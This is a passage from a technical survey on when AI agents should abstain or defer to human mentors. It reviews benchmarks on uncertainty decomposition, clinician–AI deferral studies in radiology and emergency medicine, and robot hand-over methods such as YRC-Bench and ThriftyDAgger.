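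Rabanser and Papernot tested covariate shift with digitally corrupted photographs and with tissue images from a hospital that hadn't supplied any training data. As the corruption became more severe, the classifiers moved further from the ideal order and made more of their mistakes with high confidence, so abstention became less reliable when the agent needed it most.

Engineering models have the same problem. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 methods that give a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. The hardest tests included concrete older than any specimen in the training data and a jet-engine fault absent from the training data. The ranges from the 11 methods that could not abstain contained the true value in only 40–75% of cases on average, and no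 method was consistently better than the others. The twelfth method abstained in 85% of these cases, but its ranges contained the true value in only 67% of the few concrete cases it answered.

Lawal and colleagues also found that ensembles still ranked their errors correctly under these conditions but underestimated how large the errors were. An agent that could ask only a limited number of questions could therefore still have used the ensemble to choose which cases to defer, but a threshold set on the old data would have led it to defer too few.

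Disagreement is also useful for recognising unfamiliar inputs. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), mutual information was better than total entropy for telling whether an image came from the training source. That is a different task from predicting mistakes, since a classifier can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one.

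### Estimated parts that rise and fall together

An agent can treat reducible and irreducible uncertainty differently only if its estimates of the two rank cases differently. If the estimates rank cases the same way, any positive weighting of them gives that same ranking.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, ran the first large test of this. They rebuilt 19 methods and evaluated them on 13 tasks, using ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Twelve of the methods produce a range of possible predictions for each image, so the entropy formula can split their uncertainty into two parts. They compared the two parts by *rank correlation*, which is 1 if both parts order the images identically and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10.

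Some correlation is expected, because ambiguous images on ImageNet tend to be of kinds that are rare in the training data. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues compared disagreement among human annotators with the models' reducible uncertainty and found a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found two scores from different methods, one suited to unfamiliar images and the other to ambiguous ones, whose correlation was only 0.15. They conclude that the problem comes from the formulas, not the data.

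The choice of method made little difference to abstention. Most methods were within 0.03 of each other on the area under the accuracy-coverage curve. Two methods were clearly better at detecting their own mistakes, but they also made more mistakes, so they lost this advantage when the classifier could abstain.

Paplhám and colleagues object that correlated estimates aren't necessarily wrong. A classifier may do worst on the most ambiguous images, in which case the true parts are correlated too. On CIFAR-10H, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with about fifty human labels per image, the true irreducible loss and the true excess loss had a rank correlation of 0.87. A high correlation between the estimates is therefore not enough to judge whether a split works, and the estimates have to be compared with a reference.

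### Fourteen methods and repeated human labels

Datasets with many labels per image make such a comparison possible. If 45 of 50 people call an image a cat, Paplhám and colleagues treat the true probability of "cat" as 90%. They can then calculate a classifier's excess loss on each image, which they couldn't do with only one label per image. They tested 14 methods on CIFAR-10H, on eight smaller image collections from the DCIC suite, and on APPA-REAL, a set of faces with several guesses of each person's age.

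Two images from their paper show why the target matters. People split evenly between "cat" and "dog" on the first, and the classifier gives each label a probability of 50%. Under the logarithmic loss, the expected loss is 0.69, none of it excess. On the second, everyone says "cat" but the classifier gives "cat" a probability of only 55%. The expected loss is 0.60, all of it excess. If the classifier may reject only one image, it should reject the first to minimise risk and the second to minimise excess loss.

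The researchers used each method's estimate of reducible uncertainty for four tasks: selective prediction, finding the images with the most excess loss, recognising images from other datasets, and choosing which images people should label next. The table shows how four of the 14 methods ranked on CIFAR-10H, where 1 is the best. "Near" images come from a similar dataset and "far" images from very different ones.

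| Method | Selective prediction | Excess loss | Unfamiliar images, near | Unfamiliar images, far | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network (one network that outputs a range of probabilities) | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 90.3% |
| SWAG (networks sampled from late in one training run) | 2 | 2 | 11 | 12 | 90.0% |
| DDU (how common similar inputs were in training) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 95.2% |
| Deep ensemble (five separately trained networks) | 7 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 95.9% |

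Across all 14 methods, the rankings for selective prediction and excess loss had a correlation of 0.96. The ranking for excess loss barely correlated with the rankings for unfamiliar images, at 0.18 for near images and 0.04 for far ones. Randomness in training does not explain this, because repeating the excess-loss test with different random starting values gave rankings that correlated at 0.93. On the DCIC collections, the median correlation with excess loss was 0.81 for selective prediction and 0.21 for unfamiliar images. The correlations for unfamiliar images were higher on APPA-REAL, at 0.64 and 0.47.

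A designer who chooses an uncertainty method because it recognises unfamiliar inputs well may therefore get one that is poor at finding the cases a better-informed mentor would improve. The first four rankings in the table also reflect only how well each method orders the cases, adjusted for the classifier's quality. The evidential network ranked first for excess loss after this adjustment, but had the largest average excess loss of all 14 methods before it. An agent built on it would be fairly good at identifying its worst forecasts, but its forecasts would still be poor.

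If the mentor knows the true probabilities, the agent should defer where its excess loss is high. On CIFAR-10H, total uncertainty was at least as good as estimated reducible uncertainty for identifying the images with high excess loss, for all 14 methods. This held both under the logarithmic loss and when every mistake counted as 1. In the second case the difference could be large. On a scale where 0 is the ideal order and 1 is a random one, the deep ensemble scored 0.07 with total uncertainty and 0.35 with reducible uncertainty. Its five networks probably agreed on the most likely answer for most images, so the estimate of reducible uncertainty would have done little to distinguish those images from one another.

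However, CIFAR-10H is an easy test for total uncertainty. The true risk and the true excess loss rank its images almost identically, with a typical correlation of 0.99, so a score that tracked one would also track the other.

Excess loss was also a poor guide to which cases an agent could learn most from. When Paplhám and colleagues used the classifier's true excess loss to choose which DCIC images to label, the retrained classifiers were typically no more accurate than when the images were chosen at random. Labelling an odd image may correct a large error on that image but improve the classifier little on others. An agent that asks its mentor for help to improve later decisions therefore needs a different score from one that asks for help with the present case.

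### Where the two kinds of loss differ

The split is most likely to be useful on data where risk and excess loss rank the cases differently. The rankings clearly differed on two of the DCIC datasets, Pig and Treeversity#6.

Paplhám and colleagues tested how close each method could get to the optimal weighted sums of the true irreducible and reducible parts by using its own estimates of the two. For each method, they tried hundreds of weightings of these estimates, including negative weights, and compared the resulting coverage, risk and excess loss with the best achievable combinations. They chose the weights and thresholds using the test answers, which a working agent would not have.

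On a scale from 0 for the optimum to 1 for a random order, the best weighted sums left a median gap of 0.40 on Pig and 0.28 on Treeversity#6. These gaps were typically only 4% (Pig) and 9% (Treeversity#6) smaller than the gap left by the same method's best single estimate (total, reducible or irreducible uncertainty). One method reduced its gap by 22% on Treeversity#6, but most improved far less.

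This is strong evidence against relying on current estimates of the two parts of uncertainty, since even weights chosen with hindsight helped so little. It is weaker evidence against the distinction between them, because the large remaining gaps mean that a score based on the true parts would have done much better, and because the test used only two datasets and one type of network.

The distinction may also matter more for better classifiers. When Paplhám and colleagues trained on the full spread of human labels instead of one label per image, the median share of risk due to excess loss fell from 59% to 37%, and the correlation between risk and excess loss fell from 0.95 to 0.76. As a classifier learns more from the data, a larger share of its remaining risk is irreducible, so total uncertainty becomes a worse guide to how much a better-informed mentor could add.

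### An experiment in which separate estimates chose differently

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. The model first predicts *concepts* that a person can understand, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, then uses them to predict the overall rating. Five versions of the concept predictor share one language model, and their disagreement is the estimate of reducible uncertainty. A separate part of the network learns to estimate irreducible uncertainty from cases in which human annotators couldn't tell what the review implied, so the two estimates don't come from the same formula.

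The two estimates measured different things. On the restaurant reviews, the irreducible estimate correlated at up to 0.785 with how often annotators answered "unknown", compared with 0.356 for the best existing method. Without those annotations for training, the correlation fell to between 0.36 and 0.52, depending on the substitute. Disagreement between the predictors was higher when the model was wrong, but the correlation was only about 0.3.

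Mukherjee and colleagues then replaced some of the predicted concepts with the correct ones, as a mentor might. Correcting the concepts with the highest irreducible uncertainty raised accuracy by an average of 18.9 percentage points, compared with 4.3 points for those with the highest reducible uncertainty.

This is the opposite of what the popular proposal implies, but it fits the formula sI + kR. The correct concept gives the model information it can't get from the text, so it can remove irreducible loss. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that annotators disagree most about concepts that strongly affect the rating, while the predictors often disagree about rare concepts that hardly affect it. A real mentor might do less well, because someone reading the same ambiguous review may not know the answer either.

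The experiment doesn't show that splitting uncertainty is better than using the total. The reported comparison has no figures for total uncertainty or for a random choice of concepts, and it covers only three runs on two datasets. One dataset has only four concepts, so it is unclear what correcting the top five means there.

The paper also sorts whole reviews into four groups, according to whether each estimate is above or below its median.

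| Reducible estimate | Irreducible estimate | Model's accuracy | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 78.8% | Automate |
| High | Low | 56.6% | Collect training data |
| Low | High | 85.7% | Human review |
| High | High | 65.3% | Abstain |

The model was most accurate on the group it would send to people. If a person were right 90% of the time in every group, having people check that group would raise accuracy by about 4 percentage points, while having them check the group marked for data collection would raise it by about 33. Mukherjee and colleagues want people to look at the ambiguous reviews because reasonable readers may disagree about them, even when the model's answer matches the recorded one. Their argument is about who should make a judgement call, which accuracy doesn't measure.

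The table gives some support for keeping the two estimates separate. Accuracy was much lower when the predictors disagreed, and somewhat higher when the text was ambiguous. Adding the estimates into a single score would have obscured the disagreement between predictors, which was the more useful signal.

### What annotator disagreement can stand for

These experiments all rely on human labels to represent irreducible uncertainty. That is reasonable when the task is to predict what people will say about an input and the labelers saw only that input. The labels then show how well an ideal decider could do with the same information.

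These experiments don't show how well an individual mentor would do. Suppose 60% of annotators call an image a cat and 40% call it a dog. A decider who knows these shares will say "cat" and match a randomly chosen label 60% of the time, while a randomly chosen annotator will match another's label only 52% of the time. Excess loss measured against the whole group can therefore overstate how much one of its members would help.

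Disagreement isn't a reliable measure of uncertainty about facts, either. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so annotators may disagree about an animal that would be obvious to a mentor with a larger photograph. Annotators can also all choose the same wrong label, in which case the labels show no uncertainty.

The number of labels per image matters too. If 80% of people would call an image a cat, five annotators will all agree about a third of the time, making the image look unambiguous. With fifty annotators, this would almost never happen.

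More data may not remove all of the loss above the annotators' irreducible loss. Paplhám and colleagues point out that their measure of this excess loss includes errors from a network that is too simple or badly trained. On CIFAR-10H, more data did remove much of the excess loss, which fell on average from 2.19 with 2,000 training labels to 0.59 with 10,000. A network trained on 45,000 images with a different procedure reached 0.34.

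For an assistant that serves one person, other people's disagreement can be misleading. Users may be evenly split over whether to keep a Thursday meeting even though each has a firm preference.

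## Studies of what human experts add

Studies of radiologists and emergency physicians record an expert's decision on each case alongside the outcome, so they show what a particular mentor would add more directly than annotators' labels do. An expert who is less accurate than an algorithm overall can still know something about certain patients that the algorithm can't get from its inputs, but those patients are hard to identify in advance.

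### A test for knowledge the agent lacks

Suppose two patients have identical records, and a physician correctly says that one is in danger and the other isn't. If physicians can do this more often than chance would allow, they must be using information that the records leave out. Few patients have identical records, however, so Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, instead group cases that no predictor in a chosen class can tell apart. A group S qualifies if every predictor f in the class satisfies

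|Cov(f(x), y | x in S)| ≤ α

where x stands for the inputs, y for the outcome and α for a small tolerance. The covariance, Cov, is zero when two quantities show no tendency to rise and fall together. Within such a group, the predictors' outputs therefore say almost nothing about the outcome. The test is whether the expert's judgement still does.

Suppose 100 emails look the same to all the assistant's predictors. The user needed the original meeting slot in 50 of them, so the assistant can only forecast 50% for each. The user says "keep the slot" for 50 emails and "move it" for the other 50, and is right about 35 in each group. The covariance between the user's answer and the outcome is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10. If the user had been guessing, it would have been close to zero.

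Alur and colleagues prove that, within that group, a linear forecast from the expert's answer has a squared error at least 4 Cov² − 2α lower than that of any predictor in the class. With α at zero, the bound here is 0.04, which matches the fall in the assistant's squared error from 0.25 to 0.21 when it forecasts 70% or 30% according to the user's answer.

If we add 100 emails on which the assistant is right 95% of the time and the user 60%, the assistant is right on 72.5% of all 200 emails and the user on 65%. If the assistant leaves the first group to the user and handles the second itself, accuracy rises to 82.5%. That is ten percentage points higher than the assistant achieves alone, even though the user is less accurate on average.

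The meaning of a positive result depends on the class of predictors. If the class contains every possible function of the inputs, the expert must have side information and can remove some of the irreducible loss. If the class is narrower, the expert may only be making better use of the same inputs, which a stronger model could learn to do.

### X-rays that eight algorithms read the same way

Alur and colleagues applied the test to eight leading algorithms for reading chest X-rays. On 500 held-out X-rays, three radiologists were about as good as the algorithms at diagnosing atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. But for 148 patients, all eight algorithms answered "collapsed". The reported rates for this group correspond to the following counts.

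| Decider | Collapsed lungs found (of 106) | Other patients cleared (of 42) | Correct (of 148) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

The radiologists' answers carried information that the algorithms' answers didn't. Yet if every mistake is equally bad, handing over all 148 cases gains one correct diagnosis at best and loses nine at worst. All three radiologists do better than the algorithms if a false alarm is twice as bad as a missed collapse, and worse if a missed collapse is twice as bad as a false alarm. Showing that experts add information is therefore not enough to justify a hand-over.

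This group is also a problem for agents that defer when their models disagree. All eight algorithms gave the same answer for these patients, so an agent relying on disagreement between those answers would not have deferred, even though the radiologists had something to add.

The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so their apparent advantage came from reading the same picture differently, not from side information. The reference diagnosis was the majority vote of five other radiologists, so part of that advantage could come from habits that radiologists share.

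In a second task, people looked at photographs of groups who had just attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The algorithms used only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, so in this task the humans did have more information. An algorithm built from shallow decision trees was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of human participants. Human guesses still correlated with the outcome within every set of photographs that the trees couldn't tell apart. This was true even of participants who had seen no worked examples.

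### Emergency patients with the same risk score

Physicians who can examine a patient have a clearer source of side information. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) studied 3,617 emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, the condition in the earlier anticoagulant example. They counted a physician's decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would receive urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or be discharged and then readmitted within 30 days.

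The physicians did badly on plain accuracy. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had one of these outcomes, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 7 on the standard risk scale would have been right 79% of the time.

Accuracy treats an unnecessary admission and a missed emergency as equally bad, but the physicians evidently didn't. They caught 99% of the patients who had one of the outcomes, whereas the cut-off of 7 would have caught 73%. Per 1,000 patients, the physicians missed roughly 110 fewer emergencies and made about 350 more unnecessary admissions. Their decisions were therefore better than that cut-off if missing an emergency is more than about three times as bad as admitting someone unnecessarily. Lower cut-offs come closer to the physicians' 99%, and admitting everyone with a score above 2 would have caught 97%.

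The researchers first compared patients with identical values on all nine of the score's inputs, to see whether the physicians had information the score lacked. The 2,893 patients in the training data fell into 669 such groups, about four patients each, too few to tell who would benefit from a physician's opinion. The researchers then used shallow decision trees to sort patients into seven larger groups that no such tree could divide further. Physicians' decisions still correlated with outcomes within these groups.

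But the gain was small. On 724 held-out patients, adding the physician's decision to the forecast reduced its squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance. The admission decision can also affect the recorded outcome, since only admitted patients can receive urgent treatment in hospital. Alur and colleagues think this problem is limited, because specialists usually decided on the treatment and the data include readmissions.

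The seven groups can still serve as a deference rule. In each group, the hospital can admit everyone, discharge everyone or leave the decision to the physician. One such policy consults physicians in a single group and automates 86% of decisions. It catches 97.4% of emergencies, compared with 99.7% for the physicians on the same patients, and lowers the admission rate for patients without emergencies from 77.0% to 53.6%. That is about 10 more missed emergencies and 136 fewer unnecessary admissions per 1,000 patients. Clinical guidelines call for catching at least 99% of emergencies, so the researchers caution that this policy may be unsuitable for real use. A more cautious policy automates only the admission of the highest-risk group (7.6% of patients) and matches the physicians' results exactly.

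### Dividing scans between AI and clinicians

CoDoC, an early system for medical deferral, uses much less information about each case. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*. It works with an existing diagnostic AI without changing it. From past cases, CoDoC learns how often the AI and the clinicians were right at each level of the AI's confidence score, and it defers to the clinicians at the levels where they did better. Because it compares the two directly, it doesn't have to assume that clinicians help most when the AI is least confident.

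The researchers tested it on historical readings of mammograms and of chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening. Each cell below gives sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the decider flags), then specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the decider clears).

| Setting | Clinicians alone | AI alone | With deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, two readers plus arbitration | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 68.3%, 96.9% |
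| US mammograms, one reader | 50.0%, 88.0% | 48.3%, 86.3% | 50.0%, 91.2% |
| Tuberculosis, AI system 3 | 89.4%, 62.4% | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% |
| Tuberculosis, AI system 5 | 89.4%, 62.4% | 92.8%, 69.1% | 91.8%, 71.7% |

In the UK data, the combination was more accurate than two human readers and reduced human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. In the US data, the human reader could also consult a three-dimensional scan, which probably gave them side information. For UK readers whose decisions CoDoC hadn't learned from, sensitivity still rose by an average of 5.4 percentage points and specificity by 0.9.

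All five commercial tuberculosis systems were at least slightly better than the radiologists on both sensitivity and specificity. Deferring to the radiologists still improved three of them. System 3 and the radiologists had almost identical averages, but the combination cleared five more of every 100 people without tuberculosis, so the system and the radiologists must have been making different mistakes. The two strongest systems did not improve significantly. With system 5, deferral raised specificity but lowered sensitivity.

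To find out whether a better rule could have helped these two, Dvijotham and colleagues trained CoDoC on the test answers themselves and let it defer in up to ten separate ranges of confidence, but it still hardly improved on the AI alone. That limit applies to rules that use only the confidence score. If the radiologists outperform the AI on one kind of X-ray but not on another with the same score, CoDoC can't defer on one and not the other.

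*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) similarly reports that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage of liver scarring, while the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. Routing cases between them reduced the number that radiologists had to assess by 73.7–92.0%.

These results come from replaying past decisions. Google DeepMind (2023) describes CoDoC's settings as hypothetical, and clinicians may behave differently when they know a machine has selected a case for them.

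### When clinicians have the last word

*Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes a newer study of a Google system working with human readers in Britain's National Health Service, where two readers assess each mammogram and a panel settles certain cases. On past mammograms from 115,973 women, the system alone detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, with no loss of specificity.

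The researchers then replaced the second reader with the AI in a set of 45,602 women. Twenty-two accredited readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it. When the AI was the second reader, they saw the first reader's opinion, the AI's result and the areas the AI had marked. Overall sensitivity and specificity were no worse than with two human readers, and the number of human readings fell by an estimated 46%.

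The panels removed many false alarms, but they also wrongly overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer. Doctors had originally found most of these women's cancers only between screenings or at the next screening. The AI had flagged these women correctly, but the panels had the final decision. This kind of loss can occur when an agent gives a mentor control of the decision instead of just hearing their advice, even if the agent was right to ask. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of ways for clinicians and AI to diagnose together, suggests in its discussion that poor collaboration may be a key obstacle now that language models diagnose well by themselves.

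### Mentors who are weaker than the agent

AI clearly outperforms human experts in a growing number of tasks. *Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis* (2026) pools eight studies in which AI and clinicians assessed the same patients. The AI's sensitivity and specificity were both 88%, compared with 77% and 80% for the clinicians, although the studies' methods and the clinicians' experience varied considerably.

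The gap was much larger for MAI-DxO, the system presented in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

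If those physicians were the mentors and every mistake were equally bad, total uncertainty would be a poor reason to defer. An agent with a 50% chance of being right would still do better than a physician with a 36% chance. Even if the agent knew exactly which 17% of its diagnoses were wrong and deferred only on those, physicians who got 36% of them right would raise its accuracy by just 6 percentage points. Reducible uncertainty wouldn't justify deferring either, since a physician who knows less about a rare disease can't supply the knowledge the agent lacks.

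But the test removed one of the main reasons to ask a physician, who at the bedside could notice something that never reaches the record. In *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, the diagnostician starts with a short summary and asks questions or orders tests. A program answers from the full case report, and makes up a realistic result if the report doesn't contain one. The 36% is therefore the accuracy of one kind of mentor, a generalist working alone, with no side information. A hospital might send such cases to a specialist team.

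A mentor who is weaker on average is still worth asking when they have side information, as the emergency patients show. But the agent should usually ask for that information instead of handing over the diagnosis. A nurse can help by reporting that a patient looks much worse than an hour ago, even if the nurse couldn't name the disease.

The mentor may also know what people want. In the bleeding study, the comparison between physicians and the risk score depended on how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to admit someone needlessly, and we can't learn that from a more accurate forecast. An agent also can't infer from a correct diagnosis which risks a patient is willing to take, so it still has to ask the patient even if it diagnoses better than every physician in the hospital.

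A person's authority can also be a reason for an AI agent to defer, as explained earlier in the discussion of who should accept a grave risk. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) argues that higher average accuracy alone does not legally oblige clinicians to follow an AI. The 93 cancers on which the AI was overruled show the harm that can result when the person with authority is also the weaker judge.

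## Experiments in simulated control and robotics

A robot's action changes the situation it faces next, whereas a radiologist's reading of one scan doesn't change the next scan. Handing over control now can therefore prevent trouble ten steps later. The agent also has to decide when to take control back.

The rule T > M + c still applies if both losses include everything that follows. Let r be the reward from the current step and V(s′) the reward the agent can expect from the next state s′ onwards, allowing for later hand-overs. The agent should hand over if

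E[r + V(s′) | mentor acts] − c > E[r + V(s′) | agent acts]

where c is now the price of one step under the mentor's control.

Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward of 1 for crossing a building but gets stuck in a narrow doorway 40% of the time. A mentor can steer it through the doorway in one step or free it in five steps once it is stuck, and each step of help reduces the reward by 0.1. The robot's expected reward is 0.9 if it asks for help before the doorway, 0.8 if it waits until it is stuck, and 0.6 if it never asks. If it got stuck only 10% of the time, waiting would be better than asking beforehand, with an expected reward of 0.95 rather than 0.9.

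### An agent that has never worked with its mentor

Danesh and colleagues built YRC-Bench, a benchmark for learning to yield and request control. A novice first masters a set of training tasks alone, then faces changed tasks with a mentor it has never worked with. The 19 environments are three grid mazes, 11 video games and five robot-arm tasks. In one maze, the novice learns to find a key and open a door on a 5×5 grid and is tested on an 8×8 grid. The mentors are programs, and those in the mazes and games were trained on the test tasks.

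The researchers compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies, scoring each over a range of prices for help. The methods use four kinds of signal:

- *Confidence scores* include top-choice probability and entropy, as in the classifier experiments.
- *Novelty detection* uses a network that places familiar states close to a central point and flags any state that lands far from it.
- *Random querying* asks with a fixed probability at every step.
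- *Learned policies* come from reinforcement learning with the real mentor on the test tasks. An ordinary agent wouldn't have this access, so they serve as an estimate of the best possible result.

The first three need a threshold or a probability, which the designer must choose without access to the mentor or the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues do this by simulating the test on the training tasks. A less-trained copy of the novice stands in for the novice, and the fully trained novice stands in for the mentor. The designer tries a range of settings and keeps the one that scores best. The less-trained copy should do about as badly on the training tasks as the real novice will on the test tasks, so the designer needs a rough estimate of the novice's test performance. The researchers left out environments where they couldn't match the two closely enough.

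No single method came first in more than three environments. Methods tuned by rehearsal came first in 14 of the 19, and fixed rules (always ask, never ask, or toss a coin at every step to decide whether to ask) came first in the other five. Random querying with a tuned probability also beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Confidence scores did significantly better than novelty detection in ten environments, mostly games and robot-arm tasks.

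The learned policies did substantially better than the best ordinary method in ten environments. On one packing task, the weakest learned policy scored 0.83, against 0.73 for the best ordinary method. On the other four robot-arm tasks, the learned policies led by at least 21–40%. Simple methods came close to the learned policies in only three environments, two mazes and a climbing game. Choosing thresholds under the real test conditions helped noticeably in only two environments, so poor thresholds weren't the main cause of the gap.

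Danesh and colleagues conclude that a threshold on a single score is too simple a policy. But the learned policies had also practised with the mentor, so they could discover where the mentor did better, and the experiment doesn't separate this explanation from the first. In 15 of the 19 environments, the learned policies did better when they could see the scene than when they had only the novice's internal signals. Those signals may reflect T, but the novice developed them without a mentor, so they contain no direct information about M.

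### Separate triggers for novelty and risk

An earlier design combines two signals. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, train a robot to imitate a person who occasionally takes over. The robot hands over in state s if

Novelty(s) > δ or Risk(s) > β

To measure novelty, the researchers train several copies of the robot's policy on different random samples of the person's demonstrations. Novelty is the variance of the actions the copies output, so it estimates reducible uncertainty. Risk is one minus the estimated chance that the robot will reach its goal if it continues, with later success counting for less. Risk is close to T if failure has a loss of 1. Novelty alone could miss danger because the copies may agree in a tight spot where the robot still fails often. The risk estimate is unreliable in states unlike any the robot has seen.

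The thresholds δ and β are set from a budget for requests. If the designer allows requests in 1% of steps, each threshold is set so that 1% of the states the robot has visited exceed it. Each trigger gets the whole budget, so together they can use up to twice as much. In a simulated task of threading a ring over a cylinder, novelty triggered a hand-over in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%.

Hoque and colleagues then removed each trigger in turn. They also tested a version in which the person watched the robot and decided when to step in.

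| Trigger | Person's actions per successful training run | Successes alone after training (of 100) | Successes with help after training (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty and risk | 43.6 | 73 | 20 |
| Risk only | 35.1 | 49 | 12 |
| Novelty only | 7.8 | 49 | 18 |
| The person decides | 20.3 | 57 | 20 |

Removing either trigger lowered the success rate without help by 24 percentage points. But the robot with only the novelty trigger had also seen far fewer corrections, which may explain much of its drop. The last column is more relevant to when to defer. With only the risk trigger, the robot asked for help about once every three successful runs and failed 8 of 20 runs, so its risk estimate probably missed many of its failures. The difference between 18 and 20 successes could easily be due to chance.

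The researchers also had ten people supervise three simulated robots at once while playing a memory game. With both triggers, the robots averaged 9.2 completed tasks per session, compared with 5.1 under the next-best rules, and the players found 33 pairs of cards instead of 21. On a physical surgical robot that routed a cable around pegs, the method succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts without help and in all 15 with help.

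### Variable returns and conflicting value estimates

Two other studies each rely on one kind of uncertainty. Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, present HULA, an agent that asks when its *return*, the total reward from now on, is highly variable. During training it learns the average return and the average squared return from each state, which give the variance:

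Var(R) = E[R²] − E[R]²

This measures total uncertainty about the return. By the end of training, though, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from chance or from things the agent can't see, so it is largely irreducible.

The other agent, RCMP, asks for advice when its value estimates diverge. Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give its network five outputs, each estimating how much reward every action will bring. The variance between these estimates approximates reducible uncertainty and shrinks as the agent learns.

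HULA's mentors can remove uncertainty that is irreducible for the agent. On the slippery grids, the agent moves as intended only 45% of the time and otherwise moves in a random direction, but the mentor never slips. In a maze, the agent sees only the 5×5 patch around it and can't tell some places apart, while the mentor sees the whole map. In the formula sI + kR, s is large for these mentors.

HULA never called the mentor during training. On a grid full of traps, it did about as well as a rival that had made roughly 70,000 training calls, and in the maze it did better when allowed between three and eight calls. The rival did better on a grid with a dangerous shortcut, where it had learned to head for the shortcut and call for help there, whereas HULA had learned to avoid it. An agent that chooses its route without counting on later help can therefore miss the states where help is most valuable.

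An agent using RCMP asks a mentor for advice while it is still learning. In one test, a grid task, any move next to a hole has a 25% chance of ending in the hole, whether the agent or the mentor chose it. The mentor knows the best route but can't remove that risk. RCMP tied with the best competing method while using less advice, and the agent stopped asking before using all the advice it was allowed. In the video game Pong, RCMP outperformed every competing method and again used less advice.

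Both signals worked, but the studies don't show which is better, because the tasks, the mentors and the stage of learning all differed. The formula suggests that each signal suited its own mentor. A fully trained agent using RCMP's signal would rarely ask on the slippery grid, although the mentor could stop it from slipping. An agent using HULA's signal would keep asking beside the holes, where the mentor is just as likely to fall. Neither study tested these combinations of signal and mentor.

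Variance also differs from expected loss. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the agent succeeds with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). This is 0.09 whether the agent succeeds 90% or 10% of the time, and zero if it is certain to fail. HULA would therefore be no more likely to ask in a state where it is almost certain to fail than in one where it is almost certain to succeed.

Nuttall's *Uncertainty Methods in Active Reinforcement Learning* (2022) comes closer to a direct comparison by testing three signals within RCMP on four standard control tasks. Two signals measure disagreement, one between separate networks and the other between versions of one network with random parts switched off. The third comes from a network trained to predict the noise in its own value estimates, and is meant to capture irreducible uncertainty. Agents using the third signal learned significantly faster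 on two tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a two-link arm. On the other two, results with this signal did not differ significantly from results with disagreement between separate networks.

Most of these tasks have deterministic physics, so the third signal probably reflected instability in training rather than chance, although the result seems to favour irreducible uncertainty even while an agent is learning. Nuttall also applied the same threshold to signals of very different sizes. On the pole task, one disagreement measure triggered all 2,000 allowed requests in the first 25 episodes, while the other triggered hardly any before episode 30. The comparison therefore partly reflects when each agent made its requests.

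### Disagreement that makes no difference to the outcome

Disagreement about actions can also be harmless, since a robot's policies may propose different ways to pick up a cup that would all succeed. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) bases the decision to defer on predicted outcomes instead. The robot samples ten plans and predicts the result of each with a learned simulator. It then uses a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, to check which results match the instruction.

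As in Ren and colleagues' robot planner, a conformal threshold narrows the options. The robot acts if one option remains, asks the user if several do, and asks a person to take over if only "none of the above" remains.

People had to control the robot in 6% of steps when it sorted cups, compared with 16% when it asked based on disagreement between policies. When it inserted a block, the figures were 5% and 26%. Yuan and colleagues counted each clarifying question as one step. Their guarantee assumes that the predicted outcomes are accurate, so a poor simulator could leave the robot confident in a plan that fails.

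A robot also has to ask early enough for someone to help. *LM-X* (2026) raises an alarm when uncertainty rises suddenly, rather than when it is high. On real robot tasks, with the threshold set to give false alarms in 10% of successful runs, the alarm came an average of 1.54 seconds before a failure. Another program could perhaps respond in time, but a person busy with something else probably couldn't.

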